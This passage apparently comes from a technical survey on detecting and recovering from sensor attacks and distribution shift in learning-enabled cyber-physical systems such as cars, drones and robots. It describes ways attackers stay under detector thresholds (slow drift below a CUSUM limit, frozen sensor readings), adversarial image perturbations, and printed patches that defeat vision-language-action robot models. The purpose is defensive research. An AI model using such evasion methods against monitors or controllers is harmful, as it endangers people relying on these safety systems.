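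### Unfamiliar data and actual danger

Distribution shift can make a learned controller fail even when every sensor is intact, so earlier researchers tried to raise an alarm whenever incoming data differed from the training data. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) applied this approach to a simulated emergency braking system in which one neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images and another sets the braking force.

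The detector reconstructs each camera image with a network trained on familiar images, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. It gives more weight to the parts of the image that influenced the distance estimate, so an odd detail in the sky won't necessarily cause an alarm. In the simulations, it detected several kinds of shift with few false alarms.

Knowing what caused a shift helps in choosing the response. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several monitors at once. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. If the camera degrades, the images change but the aircraft's typical distance from the centreline doesn't, so only the monitor on the images should react. At an unfamiliar airport, the monitor on the distances should react too. Which monitors react therefore indicates whether to replace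 the camera or collect more training data.

Each monitor contains a network that classifies data as old or new. If nothing has changed, the network does no better than chance. Each correct classification multiplies a running score by about 1.46, each wrong one by about 0.54, and the monitor raises an alert when the score reaches 100. This rule limits the probability of a false alert to 1%. The fastest possible alert takes 13 correct classifications in a row.

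In 100 simulated trials, the monitors needed an average of 14.92 samples to detect a degraded camera and 21.73 to detect a new airport, compared with 38.10 and 62.80 for an earlier method. Hindy and colleagues designed their method for gradual shifts over repeated runs, and collecting this many samples could take too long in an attack that leaves only seconds to act.

An unfamiliar situation isn't always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with another cart and pole, controlled by a small neural network. They changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. With many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data, but the network still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within its limits. A detector of unfamiliar data would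 have raised unnecessary alarms. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) warn that such alarms can wear down the people who receive them, as has happened with medical monitors. They add that a controller that doesn't act on unfamiliar data leaves the machine without a decision, which is dangerous when no human can step in.

Lin and colleagues instead predict violations of a safety requirement directly. In their experiments, a neural network predicts the next five states from the last five. The monitor then computes the robustness score of the predicted path, for example the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. It subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

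The monitor adjusts the margin with a method called adaptive conformal prediction. The target in the experiments was for the true score to fall below the predicted range in at most 10% of steps. A setting, δ(t), controls the size of the margin, and a smaller δ(t) gives a larger margin:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e(t))

e(t) is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 if it was large enough. One miss lowers δ by 0.0045 and one success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over time this produces the 10% miss rate, whatever the data look like.

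The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings, the formula allows misses in about 20% of the steps of a 200-step run, and they could all occur just after conditions change. A miss means only that the margin was too small at that step, not necessarily that there was a collision.

Larger margins in unfamiliar conditions would cause more false alarms. To limit these, the monitor stores situations in which its predictions were poor, groups similar ones, and trains an extra predictor for each group. During operation, it uses whichever predictor best fits the recent motion.

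Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars, both with neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One drove through corridors 1.5 metres wide with missing or noisy laser readings. The other drove on a track with more vehicles than in training. With five of the first car's 21 laser beams missing, a monitor without a margin caught 48% of the violations, and one with ordinary conformal prediction caught 56%. The new monitor caught a larger share than its competitors in nearly every setting. However, it could warn at most five steps ahead, and Lin and Lee say it must be more efficient to run in real time.

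The monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of the state, the map and the obstacles. The missing laser beams caused errors in the controller, but the monitor still had the car's correct position. An attacker who falsified the position would cause errors in the monitor too, so the monitor complements sensor diagnosis but can't replace it.

### Attacks that never raise an alarm

The squared residual of 0.9 in the CUSUM example stayed below the drift, so it never added to the score. An attacker can exploit this if the detector predicts each reading from the previous one. Adding 0.9 metres to the error at every step keeps the squared residual at 0.81 and the score at zero, but after 20 steps the reading is wrong by 18 metres.

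An attacker can also avoid detection by freezing a sensor reading. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) models an attacker who waits until a temperature sensor reads 10 degrees or less, then keeps sending that value to both the controller and the intrusion detector. In the model, the system shuts down within 80 time steps of the attack with probability 0.99. The probability of no alarm in 1,000 steps is also 0.99.

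Better tuning can narrow such gaps, but an alarm threshold that tolerates noise will usually let an attacker cause some error undetected, so safety can't depend on the alarm alone. As a precaution, operators can calculate the worst error an attacker could cause while staying hidden, and keep the system far enough inside the safe set to survive it. Lu and colleagues describe Fail-Safe, a 2022 framework that determines how much damage the worst hidden attacks could do and issues conservative warnings in real time to keep the system safe when detectors fail. Restarts within the secure execution interval don't depend on detection either, but they don't protect against a counterfeit satellite signal.

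### The attacker's goal and the choice of response

If an attacker is steering the system, it may be possible to infer the intended destination from the route. Elnaggar and Bezzo proposed in 2018 doing this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

Suppose a hijacked delivery robot seems equally likely to be heading for a bridge or a depot. It turns left, which it would do with probability 0.9 if it were going to the bridge and 0.3 if it were going to the depot. The probability that it is going to the bridge rises to 75%, and a second turn with the same probabilities raises it to 90%. Elnaggar and Bezzo's method applies this reasoning to many possible reward functions, using random sampling to find those that best fit the observations.

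Lu and colleagues suggest penalising movement towards the attacker's destination, but this only helps if the defender still controls at least part of the system. The hijacked machine also keeps moving while the defender collects evidence about where it is going, and two destinations in the same direction may be impossible to tell apart until the machine is close to both.

The choice of response also depends on what each mistake would cost. A system can estimate the cost of every response under every explanation of the alarm, weight these costs by the probabilities and pick the response with the lowest expected cost. In an invented example, a driverless car may have a spoofed positioning receiver:

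| Response | Cost if the receiver is fine | Cost if it is spoofed | Expected cost at 2% belief | Expected cost at 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Disable the receiver and slow down | 5 | 10 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The car should continue if it estimates a 2% probability of an attack, and disable the receiver if it estimates 60%. The threshold is about 5%, well below the point where an attack becomes the more likely explanation. The simplified model behind LASE-AD puts the threshold at 50% because it treats trusting a false sensor and rejecting a good one as equally bad. That makes the mathematics easier, but a car at high speed needs a lower threshold. The car should also rule out any response that can't finish before the deadline, however low its expected loss.

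Lu and colleagues mention a 2021 scheme by Kholidy that matches responses to particular kinds of attack, but most of the recovery methods they reviewed respond to the malfunction without considering what kind of attack caused it.

### The order of repairs

After an attack or fault has disabled many components at once, there may be too few people, spare parts or computers to restore them all together. Zhao, Pithapur and Qiao treated the order of repairs as an integer program in 2016, meaning an optimisation problem whose variables can only be whole numbers. As Lu and colleagues present it, the aim is to

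maximise Σᵢ Σₜ bᵢ vᵢ(t)

over all failed devices i and all stages t from 1 to T. The utility bᵢ says how valuable device i is. The working status vᵢ(t) is 1 if the repair of device i is finished at stage t, and 0 otherwise. A device that returns early contributes its utility at more stages.

The solution must satisfy three constraints: a repair can't begin until the devices it depends on are working, it takes a certain number of stages, and it needs sufficient resources. In the "reserved" version of the program, a repair starts only when all its resources are available, while in the "opportunistic" version it starts as soon as some of them are.

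In a small example, three devices take one, two and three stages to repair. Only one can be repaired at a time, there are six stages in total, and each device has a utility of 1. A device counts as working from the stage in which its repair finishes.

| Order of repairs, by length | Stages in which they finish | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
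| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 5, 6 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |

Shortest first is the best order if the devices are independent. But if the one-stage device depends on the three-stage device, the first row is no longer possible. The best score is then 8, reached in both of the last two rows.

Differences in utility can also change the best repair order. Suppose the devices are independent again, but the three-stage device is a cooling pump with a utility of 10. Repairing the pump first, then the one-stage device, scores 44, while repairing the shortest first scores 20. Zhao and colleagues gave all 50 failed devices in their simulations the same utility, so the results don't show how the method handles devices with different utilities.

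The program counts working devices and has no variable for the physical state. If the tank that the pump cools overheats at the end of stage 2, even the order with a score of 44 is too slow. Engineers could add the recovery deadline as a constraint that certain devices must work by a certain stage. In this case the program would have no solution, because the pump needs three stages. The tank would then need other protection during the repair.

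## Rebuilding false sensor readings and keeping the controller

Once diagnosis has identified the false readings, a system can often keep its usual controller and replace those readings with data from other sensors or with estimates of what the attacked sensor should be reading. This suits learned controllers because nobody has to retrain or replace the network in an emergency, but it works only while the estimates are accurate enough.

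### Spare sensors and spare software

On a straight road, all four wheels of a car turn at about the same speed, and each can have its own sensor. Lu and colleagues describe a method that uses this redundancy. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, estimates how suspicious each sensor is, and the software gives suspicious sensors less weight when it averages the four readings.

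Suppose three sensors read 20 metres per second and an attacker makes the fourth read 10. The plain average is 17.5. If the software gives the suspect sensor a fifth of the normal weight, the average rises to 19.4, and if it excludes that sensor, the average is 20. Exclusion is best when the diagnosis is right, but reduced weight does less harm when the diagnosis is wrong, because the healthy sensor still contributes to the average. The method would also have to allow for bends, where the outer wheels turn faster than the inner ones.

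Identical sensors tend to share a weakness. A loudspeaker tuned to disturb one gyroscope will disturb every other gyroscope of the same model. One remedy is to substitute a different kind of sensor. A car's camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) can all measure the distance to an obstacle, so software can use lidar data to compute the distance the camera would have supplied. Lu and colleagues describe an algorithm that searches a map of the system's information flow for such substitutes. If the camera's distances have a guaranteed accuracy and the lidar reproduces the camera's output, the guarantee still holds. However, a neural network that learned to drive on camera distances may still be sensitive to the lidar's different pattern of small errors.

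Engineers can also duplicate software. BFT++, another scheme in the survey, runs several copies of a component on the same input. The copies differ in memory layout or processor instructions, and they can receive the input after different delays. An attack that depends on a particular memory address will probably fail on most of them, which leaves enough intact copies for the system to recover. BFT++ assumes the attacker can disrupt only one input signal within a given period.

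The scheme protects against hijacked software but not against a false sensor reading, because every copy of the neural network has the same weights and computes the same wrong command from that reading.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors a linear system can tolerate if the attacker can send any values at all. With p sensors, the maximum is

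⌈p/2 − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The limit is 2 false sensors out of 5, 1 out of 4, and none out of 2.

If an attacker falsifies half of a system's sensors, the true reading may be impossible to recover. If two of a car's four sensors measure 60 metres to a queue of traffic and the other two measure 90, either pair could be false, and no algorithm can tell which as long as the false readings describe a physically possible journey. With five sensors, two of them false, the other three agree on the true distance, and the attacker controls too few to produce a rival group of three.

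A majority of honest sensors isn't always enough, because the honest ones also have to measure the right things. Take any two different starting states and call the difference between them z. To tolerate q false sensors over T steps, the system must satisfy this condition for every nonzero z:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Each "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings at that step differ between the two cases, and the bars count the sensors in the combined set. So more than 2q sensors must each give different readings for the two starting states at some step. Equivalently, the sensors left after removing any 2q must still determine the state. If only 2q sensors differed, an attacker could falsify half of them in the first case and the other half in the second, making the readings identical. With q = 0, the condition becomes ordinary observability, meaning that unfalsified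 readings determine the state.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of the matrices A and C reaches the maximum. Real machines can easily be exceptions, because many sensors measure only one quantity. In a car with two position receivers and three speed sensors, for example, a difference in position alone never affects the speed sensors, so only two sensors respond to it and q is zero. When the two receivers disagree, correct readings from the three speed sensors don't reveal where the car started.

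A protected inner control loop can raise the number of false readings the system can tolerate. If a local controller adjusts this car's speed according to its true position, a difference in position soon causes a difference in speed, and all five sensors respond. A supervisor that receives the five readings over a vulnerable network could then tolerate two false ones. This only works if the local controller has its own readings that the attacker can't alter.

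The computation is also difficult. The ideal algorithm looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. There are 16 sets to consider with five sensors and at most two false, but about 480 billion with 40 sensors and at most 19 false. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist.

Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors, which computers can do efficiently. If five identical sensors measure one quantity, the answer is the median, so readings of 20, 20, 20, 35 and 50 give 20, while their average is 29. The faster method may tolerate fewer false sensors. It works only if the responses of any q sensors to a change in state add up to less than the responses of all the others, so a single very sensitive sensor can make it fail. Similar searches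 occur throughout control engineering, and Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparsity in control problems* that researchers usually simplify them this way or use shortcuts such as adding one element at a time.

The 2012 analysis assumes that the unattacked sensors have no noise, that the attacker keeps to the same sensors, and that nothing is known about the starting state. Lu and colleagues describe later methods for attackers who switch between sensors. A system that already has a good estimate of its state can sometimes do better than the limit.

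Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, use earlier readings to help detect false ones. Their first check rejects data unlike anything in the training data, but it would still accept a realistic fake, such as a recording of another car's trip. A second check therefore uses earlier accepted readings to predict what an uncompromised sensor should read now, and subtracts this learned prediction from the actual reading. This can expose the recording because it doesn't continue the car's own journey.

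The method doesn't assume that most sensors are uncompromised or that the set of false sensors stays the same. In the experiments, its estimates were nearly as good as those of an estimator given the list of false sensors, as long as the attacker didn't know how the check worked. To counter attackers who do know, Fang and colleagues add further checks, which reduce the worst-case error but make the estimates slightly less accurate when there is no attack.

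### Rolling forward from trusted data

If an attacker has falsified every sensor, or the only sensor for some quantity, the system has to calculate its state from trusted data. A 2018 method by Kong and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarise, stores recent readings and commands in a sliding window, adding the newest and removing the oldest at each step. The software raises an alarm if the readings in the window are inconsistent. Readings that have passed through the whole window without an alarm count as trusted.

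After an alarm, the software takes the last trusted state and applies the model once for every step since then, using the recorded commands:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t)

The hat marks an estimate. The result replaces the false reading, and the usual controller carries on.

For the car approaching a stopped queue, the last trusted state might be a distance of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. If the car neither brakes nor accelerates, the estimated distance falls by 2 metres in each 0.1-second step and reaches 80 metres after ten steps. If an attacker has added 30 metres to the distance reading, the sensor reports 110 metres, but the learned controller receives the estimated 80 metres instead and can brake in time.

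The window has to be longer than the detection delay. In the earlier CUSUM example, the slow attack raised the alarm only at its 21st step, so a window of 10 steps would have let false readings into the trusted data.

### Drift

Suppose the car estimates distance using a speed that is 0.5 metres per second too low. The estimate is then wrong by 0.5 metres after one second and by 5 metres after ten. If the controller can tolerate an error of 2 metres, the estimate is usable for four seconds.

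The car has to brake long before the ten seconds are up, but the error still takes it out of its safe set. It brakes 2.75 seconds after the attack began. By its own estimate, this is the last safe moment and it will stop 5 metres from the queue. It is actually travelling at 20.5 metres per second, so it stops only 1.6 metres away, without a collision.

Some errors grow faster than others. An error in acceleration builds up into an error in speed, which builds up into an error in position. A hovering drone has one more stage, because a wrong rotation rate builds up into a wrong tilt, which makes the drone accelerate sideways. The table gives the position error for constant errors of each kind if no other sensor corrects them. The drone row uses the small-angle formula gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the error in the rotation rate and t is the elapsed time.

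| Constant error | After 3 s | After 10 s | After 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 5 m | 10 m |
| Acceleration, 0.1 m/s² | 0.45 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| Drone's rotation rate, 0.01 rad/s (about 0.6° per second) | 0.4 m | 16 m | 131 m |

This is one reason a false gyroscope reading is much harder to replace than a false satellite position. Unstable systems are also difficult, as Andersson and Dán's cart-and-pole tests showed for a method that relied only on predictions.

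### Predictors that learn the dynamics

Roll-forward needs a model of the system, but many machines have no accurate model. One option is to fit a model to recorded data and then roll it forward as usual. Another is to train a neural network to predict the state directly. *Recovery-by-Learning* (2021) uses the second approach and needs no prior knowledge of the dynamics. After an alarm, its predictor estimates the state from historical data stored by a checkpointer and from relationships between different kinds of sensor.

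Lu and colleagues describe a predictor of this kind based on LSTNet, a network for forecasting time series. Some layers detect patterns that can occur at any time, and others track how earlier values affect later ones. The network needs plenty of data from normal operation and can overfit, reproducing its training data well but predicting poorly in new conditions.

Generative adversarial networks can also replace false readings. A generator network produces artificial data, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish it from real data. Lu and colleagues describe a conditional version in which both networks also take the time into account. After training, the discriminator detects false states, and the generator supplies replacements.

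Researchers tested this idea on the battery management system of an autonomous vehicle. One attack corrupted every sensor reading with random noise, and another replaced the battery with a worse one. The second attack exposes a possible problem with the method, because the new battery's sensors may be accurate, while a generator trained on the old battery would still supply readings typical of the old, healthy one. More generally, a generator learns to produce plausible readings, which can still be wrong for a particular vehicle at a given moment.

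A learned predictor can drift just as an equation can, because errors can build up when it uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones. Its accuracy is hardest to judge in unusual conditions, because the data used to test it come mostly from normal operation.

### Software sensors on drones and rovers

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, built a software substitute for each physical sensor. They recorded normal missions and fitted a linear model to the data. The model takes the vehicle's target state and predicts the state the vehicle will reach, so the model covers the controller as well as the vehicle. Formulas then turn the predicted state into sensor readings. For example, the predicted altitude gives the air pressure the barometer should report.

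To limit drift during normal flight, the software resets its predictions to the real readings at the start of each short window, which lasts 575 milliseconds on one of the drones. It also measures the average prediction error in each window and subtracts it in the next. This compensates for steady wind, because wind rarely changes much in half a second. Within each window, the software adds up the differences between real and predicted readings. If the total exceeds a threshold, it uses the predictions instead of the sensor's readings. It switches back to the sensor if the difference later stays small for long enough.

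Choi and colleagues tested recovery on six vehicles, two of which were real, a 3DR Solo quadcopter and a small Erle-Rover. They simulated the attacks with code that altered the readings inside the vehicle. In one test, they falsified all three of the Solo's gyroscopes while it hovered. The drone flipped over and crashed without recovery, but wobbled and held its position when recovery was on. In another test, a false satellite position 20 metres to one side pushed the Solo off its route, but with recovery it completed the route with only a small deviation. The recovery code lengthened each control cycle by at most 8.8%.

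The software sensors coped with one or two false gyroscopes out of three, whereas majority voting coped with only one. When all three were false, recovery lasted only about 3 seconds. For these cases, Choi and colleagues added angle estimates from the accelerometer and magnetometer, which reduced drift and kept the drone steadier for longer. This depends on the attacker leaving those sensors alone.

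In simulations with winds of up to 15 miles per hour, the vehicle stayed within the permitted 3-metre error for at least 10 seconds. In winds above 20 miles per hour, the time was much shorter. Choi and colleagues see the method as a way to gain time for an emergency landing or for a human to take over. Drivers of highly automated cars need about 3 to 7 seconds to take over. A machine without a human operator needs another controller or a safe stop ready before the error exceeds the limit.

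A test with the rover shows how late detection limits recovery. The attacker shifted the satellite position by about 0.00001 degrees of longitude, roughly a metre at most, while the rover drove straight ahead. The error stayed below the threshold, and the rover slowly drifted to the right. When it made a sharp turn the attacker hadn't expected, the false readings no longer fitted and the software raised the alarm. The software sensor stopped further drift but couldn't remove the error that had already built up, because the regular resets had copied false positions into the model.

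Engineers would have to rebuild the model for a learned controller, because Choi and colleagues fit theirs to the combined behaviour of the vehicle and a conventional controller. They argue that a linear model is sufficient because the linear part of such a controller dominates, which may not be true of a neural network. A model of the vehicle alone, with the network's actual commands as input, would avoid this problem.

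### Removing the attack from the signal

An attacked reading can still contain useful information. When loud sound disturbs a gyroscope or accelerometer, the sensor reports the true motion plus an added vibration. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents UnRocker, which tries to remove the vibration and keep the true motion. Because UnRocker works from current readings, it doesn't accumulate error the way roll-forward does. It would not help if the attacker replaced the reading completely, since there would be no true signal to recover.

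Ordinary filters can't separate the false signal from the drone's real movements. Drone software may sample a sensor 250 times a second, while the sound makes the sensor vibrate thousands of times a second. At such a low sampling rate, the fast vibration looks like a slow one. At exactly 250 samples per second, for example, a vibration of 5,040 hertz appears as one of 40 hertz. Small irregularities in the sampling times then spread the false signal over many frequencies, including those the drone needs for flight. A filter that removed all these frequencies would also remove the drone's real movements from the readings.

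UnRocker uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses a noisy signal and reconstructs a clean version. Its input is a window of 256 readings, about one second of data. Jeong and colleagues trained and tested it with 360 pairs of clean and disturbed recordings, each six minutes long, from simulations that ran on real flight hardware.

UnRocker's reconstructions were accurate. On one axis of a simulated drone, they reduced the standard deviation of the accelerometer error from 56.64 to 0.296 metres per second squared, and that of the gyroscope error from 2.83 to 0.013 radians per second. On a real drone with a speaker 10 centimetres from its flight board, the gyroscope error fell from 0.71 to 0.044 radians per second. The drone flew on a second set of sensors, so this test measured the quality of the reconstructed signal but not whether the drone could fly with it.

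Jeong and colleagues tested recovered signals in the control loop of a simulated drone. With recovered accelerometer data, the drone visited every waypoint, while a drone without recovery crashed. With recovered gyroscope data, it flew only briefly before the signal began to fluctuate and the drone crashed because of the delay. Sending the data to a separate server and back took 30 milliseconds, but the drone could tolerate a delay of only 24 milliseconds in gyroscope data, compared with 2.8 seconds in accelerometer data. Delaying clean gyroscope data by 30 milliseconds caused similar fluctuations. Even a nearly perfect reconstruction is of little use if it arrives too late, though a faster onboard computer might solve the problem.

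### Keeping the healthy sensors

Many roll-forward methods ignore every sensor after an alarm, in case all the readings are false. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* describes an experiment that shows the drawback of doing this. The researchers attacked two of a drone's five sensors, the satellite receiver and the accelerometer, first during take-off and then during landing. A recovery controller from earlier work ignored all five. During take-off, it had no current altitude reading and acted as if the drone were still below its target of 10 metres, so the drone climbed to 18 metres. The landing took about 20 seconds longer than planned and ended 15 metres from the destination.

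DeLorean, the paper's own framework, removes only the attacked sensors. It reconstructs their part of the state from earlier data and takes the rest from the healthy sensors. To avoid storing false data, it allows for the longest time an attack could go undetected. It then passes the combined estimate to an existing recovery controller. Using that controller makes the complete system deep recovery in Lu and colleagues' terms, although the reconstruction would also work with shallow recovery.

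The researchers tested DeLorean on four real and two simulated vehicles. It recovered them from 93% of attacks on several sensors at once. Compared with the method that ignores every sensor, it reduced deviations from the planned path by more than half and cut mission delays by a factor of 2.5. All missions under stealthy attacks succeeded. The diagnosis correctly flagged 96% of the attacked sensors, with a false positive rate of 5%. Because the diagnosis works independently of the attack detector, it also prevented many unnecessary recoveries after false alarms.

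These results depend on fairly favourable conditions. The researchers assume that the vehicle's path has no obstacles and that the mission starts in an area without attacks, where the vehicle can collect trusted data. If an attacker falsifies every sensor, diagnosis offers no advantage, and the system has to rely on old data again.

### A learned controller with estimated inputs

Choi et al. and Jeong et al. tested their methods with conventional flight controllers. The errors that remain after recovery, even small ones, may disrupt a learned controller more.

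One reason is that these errors persist. Suppose a network trains with sensor noise of typically 0.5 metres that changes at random at every step. It can learn to smooth out the noise over several readings, and averaging ten of them reduces the typical error to about 0.16 metres. If a rolled-forward estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres in the same direction at every step, averaging doesn't reduce the error. A network that copes well with noise in training may therefore not have been trained on a persistent error of the same size.

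An estimated input can also contradict the real ones. In training, the distance to an obstacle always shrinks at a rate that matches the car's speed. If the software replaces the distance with an estimate but keeps the real speed reading, the two may no longer match. A linear controller adds up the effects of both inputs, but a neural network may have learned to rely on the relationship between them, and training does not ensure that it responds sensibly when they don't match.

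The effect of an error can also vary greatly from one state to another. For example, a hypothetical network might coast when the queue is more than 42 metres away and brake fully when it is less than 40 metres away. A 2-metre error makes no difference at 80 metres, but near 41 metres it can determine whether the car brakes at all. With a linear controller that adds 0.2 metres per second squared of braking for each metre, the same error would change the command by only 0.4 metres per second squared at either distance.

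Roll-forward may not correct an unsuitable command from the network. The software calculates the next state from that command and the model. If the model predicts the command's effect wrongly, there is no real reading to check it against, and the network keeps responding to calculated states that differ more and more from the real ones.

Not every network will fail this way, and the one in Lin and colleagues' cart-and-pole experiments worked in many unfamiliar conditions. But accurate estimates alone don't show that recovery will work. Engineers have to test the network and the estimator together, with errors that persist and grow as they would during an attack. If the car's network stays safe with distance errors up to 1 metre, and the estimate drifts by 0.5 metres per second, the network can use the estimate for only two seconds before the car needs a new trustworthy reading or a different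 controller.

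## Correcting camera images and other inputs to neural networks

Roll-forward produces numbers such as a position or a speed. Many learned controllers act on camera images instead, and a false image is much harder to replace with an estimate.

### Why images are harder

A car's next position follows from its last position, its speed and the command, but its next camera image also depends on everything in view, including other cars, shadows and rain. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and no simple matrix can predict them all. The software could still predict the car's next position, but a network trained only on images cannot take a position as input.

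False images can also be hard to detect. An attacker can compute an adversarial example, an image with changes that are too small to see but alter the network's output. A simplified network might multiply each of the image's 7,056 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.1, add up the results and brake if the sum is large enough. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, random changes of 0.003 per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.025. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the sum in the same direction, which moves it by 2.1, or 84 times as much. A residual test on the pixels would probably not distinguish such small changes from camera noise.

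Other attacks are visible but look harmless. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an attack on a real robot using a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, placed in view of its camera. The robot was controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands. The patch reduced the robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. When the images were compressed or blurred as a defence, the attack success rate was still at least 69% on every group of tasks.

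Tests with random noise poorly predict the effects of such attacks. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), patches on the robot's arm made a model of this kind fail every task, while Gaussian noise caused failure in 48% of cases on average.

### Abstaining or correcting

A system that distrusts an image can either abstain from making a decision based on it or try to correct it. Lin and Lee call the first approach "detect and abstain" and argue for "monitor and recover" instead. They reason that training on more varied data helps, but a system can always meet a situation its designers left out, so it needs a way to respond during operation. To avoid needless alarms and missing commands, they propose predicting safety violations directly, as their group's safety monitor does, and modifying the incoming data so that the network can keep making decisions.

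The case against abstaining is strongest for a machine that can't stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft. It is weaker if a second controller can take over when the first abstains. A wrong correction can also make things worse by turning a visibly damaged image into a clean but misleading one.

Lin and Lee present the idea as a direction for research. Their two examples are separate systems, and the one that corrects data starts when it detects a distribution shift, not when it predicts danger. Lee and Lin's project poster, *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists adversaries and component failures among the causes of distribution shift, but the experiments on correcting data covered only natural kinds of image corruption.

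### SuperStAR and the Wasserstein distance

*DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) presents SuperStAR, a system that corrects a batch of corrupted images by applying transformations, such as noise removal or contrast adjustment, until the batch looks more like the training data. SuperStAR doesn't retrain or query the network that uses the images, so the same correction can serve different networks.

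SuperStAR measures the difference between two sets of images with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of equal size, its simplest version is

W = the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖ over all ways of pairing the sets

where x is an item from one set, y is its partner from the other, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Suppose each image had only one number, its brightness. If three training images have values of 40, 50 and 60 and three new ones have 70, 80 and 90, the best pairing gives a distance of 30. Darkening the new images by 20 reduces it to 10. The measure also reacts to changes in spread. Values of 20, 50 and 80 have the same average as the training images, but their distance is 13.3.

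Real images contain so many numbers that a reliable estimate would take a very large batch. SuperStAR therefore converts the images to greyscale and projects each one onto 5,000 numbers. These steps can make two sets of images look closer than they are, but never further apart.

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the transformations. It receives the batch's average brightness, standard deviation and entropy, which is roughly how irregular the pixel values are. It then picks one of eight actions: four kinds of noise removal, three contrast adjustments and doing nothing. The reward increases as the Wasserstein distance decreases, and it includes a term intended to discourage excessive changes to the images.

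The agent can apply up to five transformations in a row. It stops early if the next one would reduce the distance by less than 0.5%, or once the distance has fallen by 10%. A separate classifier predicts whether the distance is a useful guide to accuracy for this kind of corruption. If it isn't, SuperStAR does not change the images.

Lin and colleagues trained the agent on only two kinds of corruption, random noise and a change in brightness. They tested it on 19 kinds from ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately corrupted photographs. The networks were image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity, of one classifier with ordinary training and another whose training included many artificially altered images.

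| Corruption | Ordinary training, accuracy before → after correction | Varied training, accuracy before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% → 74.5% | 75.3% → 75.3% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in poor light) | 28.6% → 42.8% | 55.8% → 62.4% |
| Speckle noise | 36.1% → 49.3% | 60.9% → 65.7% |
| Low contrast | 35.6% → 37.7% | 56.0% → 57.4% |
| Snow | 30.5% → 29.3% | 47.7% → 46.4% |
| Fog | 42.8% → 42.8% | 54.5% → 54.5% |

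The largest gain, 14.2 percentage points on shot noise, restored only about 31% of the accuracy lost to the noise. Varied training alone helped more than correction alone, and combining the two worked best against noise. The corrections made both classifiers slightly worse on snow. SuperStAR did nothing on fog because its stopping rule ended the process too early, although a contrast adjustment would have gained 4.15 points for another of the classifiers.

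Lin and colleagues also prove that the loss of accuracy is at most a constant times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. But SuperStAR reduces the Wasserstein distance, which can be small even when the total variation distance is large, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a given correction will help.

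None of these experiments involved an attacker or a controller in a closed loop. SuperStAR also needs a batch of images with the same corruption, so it suits snowfall better than a sudden emergency. One demonstration used 1,000 images, which a camera taking 30 a second would need 33 seconds to collect. The method assumes independent samples, but successive images from a moving car are much more alike than that.

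A crafted attack would be hard for SuperStAR even to detect. Changing 7,056 pixels by 0.003 each moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.25, while two ordinary images whose pixels typically differ by 0.2 are about 17 apart. The attack therefore can't change the Wasserstein distance between the sets of images by more than about 0.25, however much it changes the network's output.

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) applies image correction to robots. A separate network restores images affected by electronic noise, dead pixels or dirt on the lens before the robot's model receives them. In tests on two sets of robot tasks, the network kept success rates close to those with clean images, even with severe corruption. Like SuperStAR, it leaves the robot's own model unchanged and addresses damaged images rather than attacks.

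### Replacing a suspect image

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early defence for attacked policies. A second network predicts the current video-game frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. The policy chooses an action for each of the observed and predicted frames. If the two actions differ greatly, the system flags an attack and uses the action from the predicted frame.

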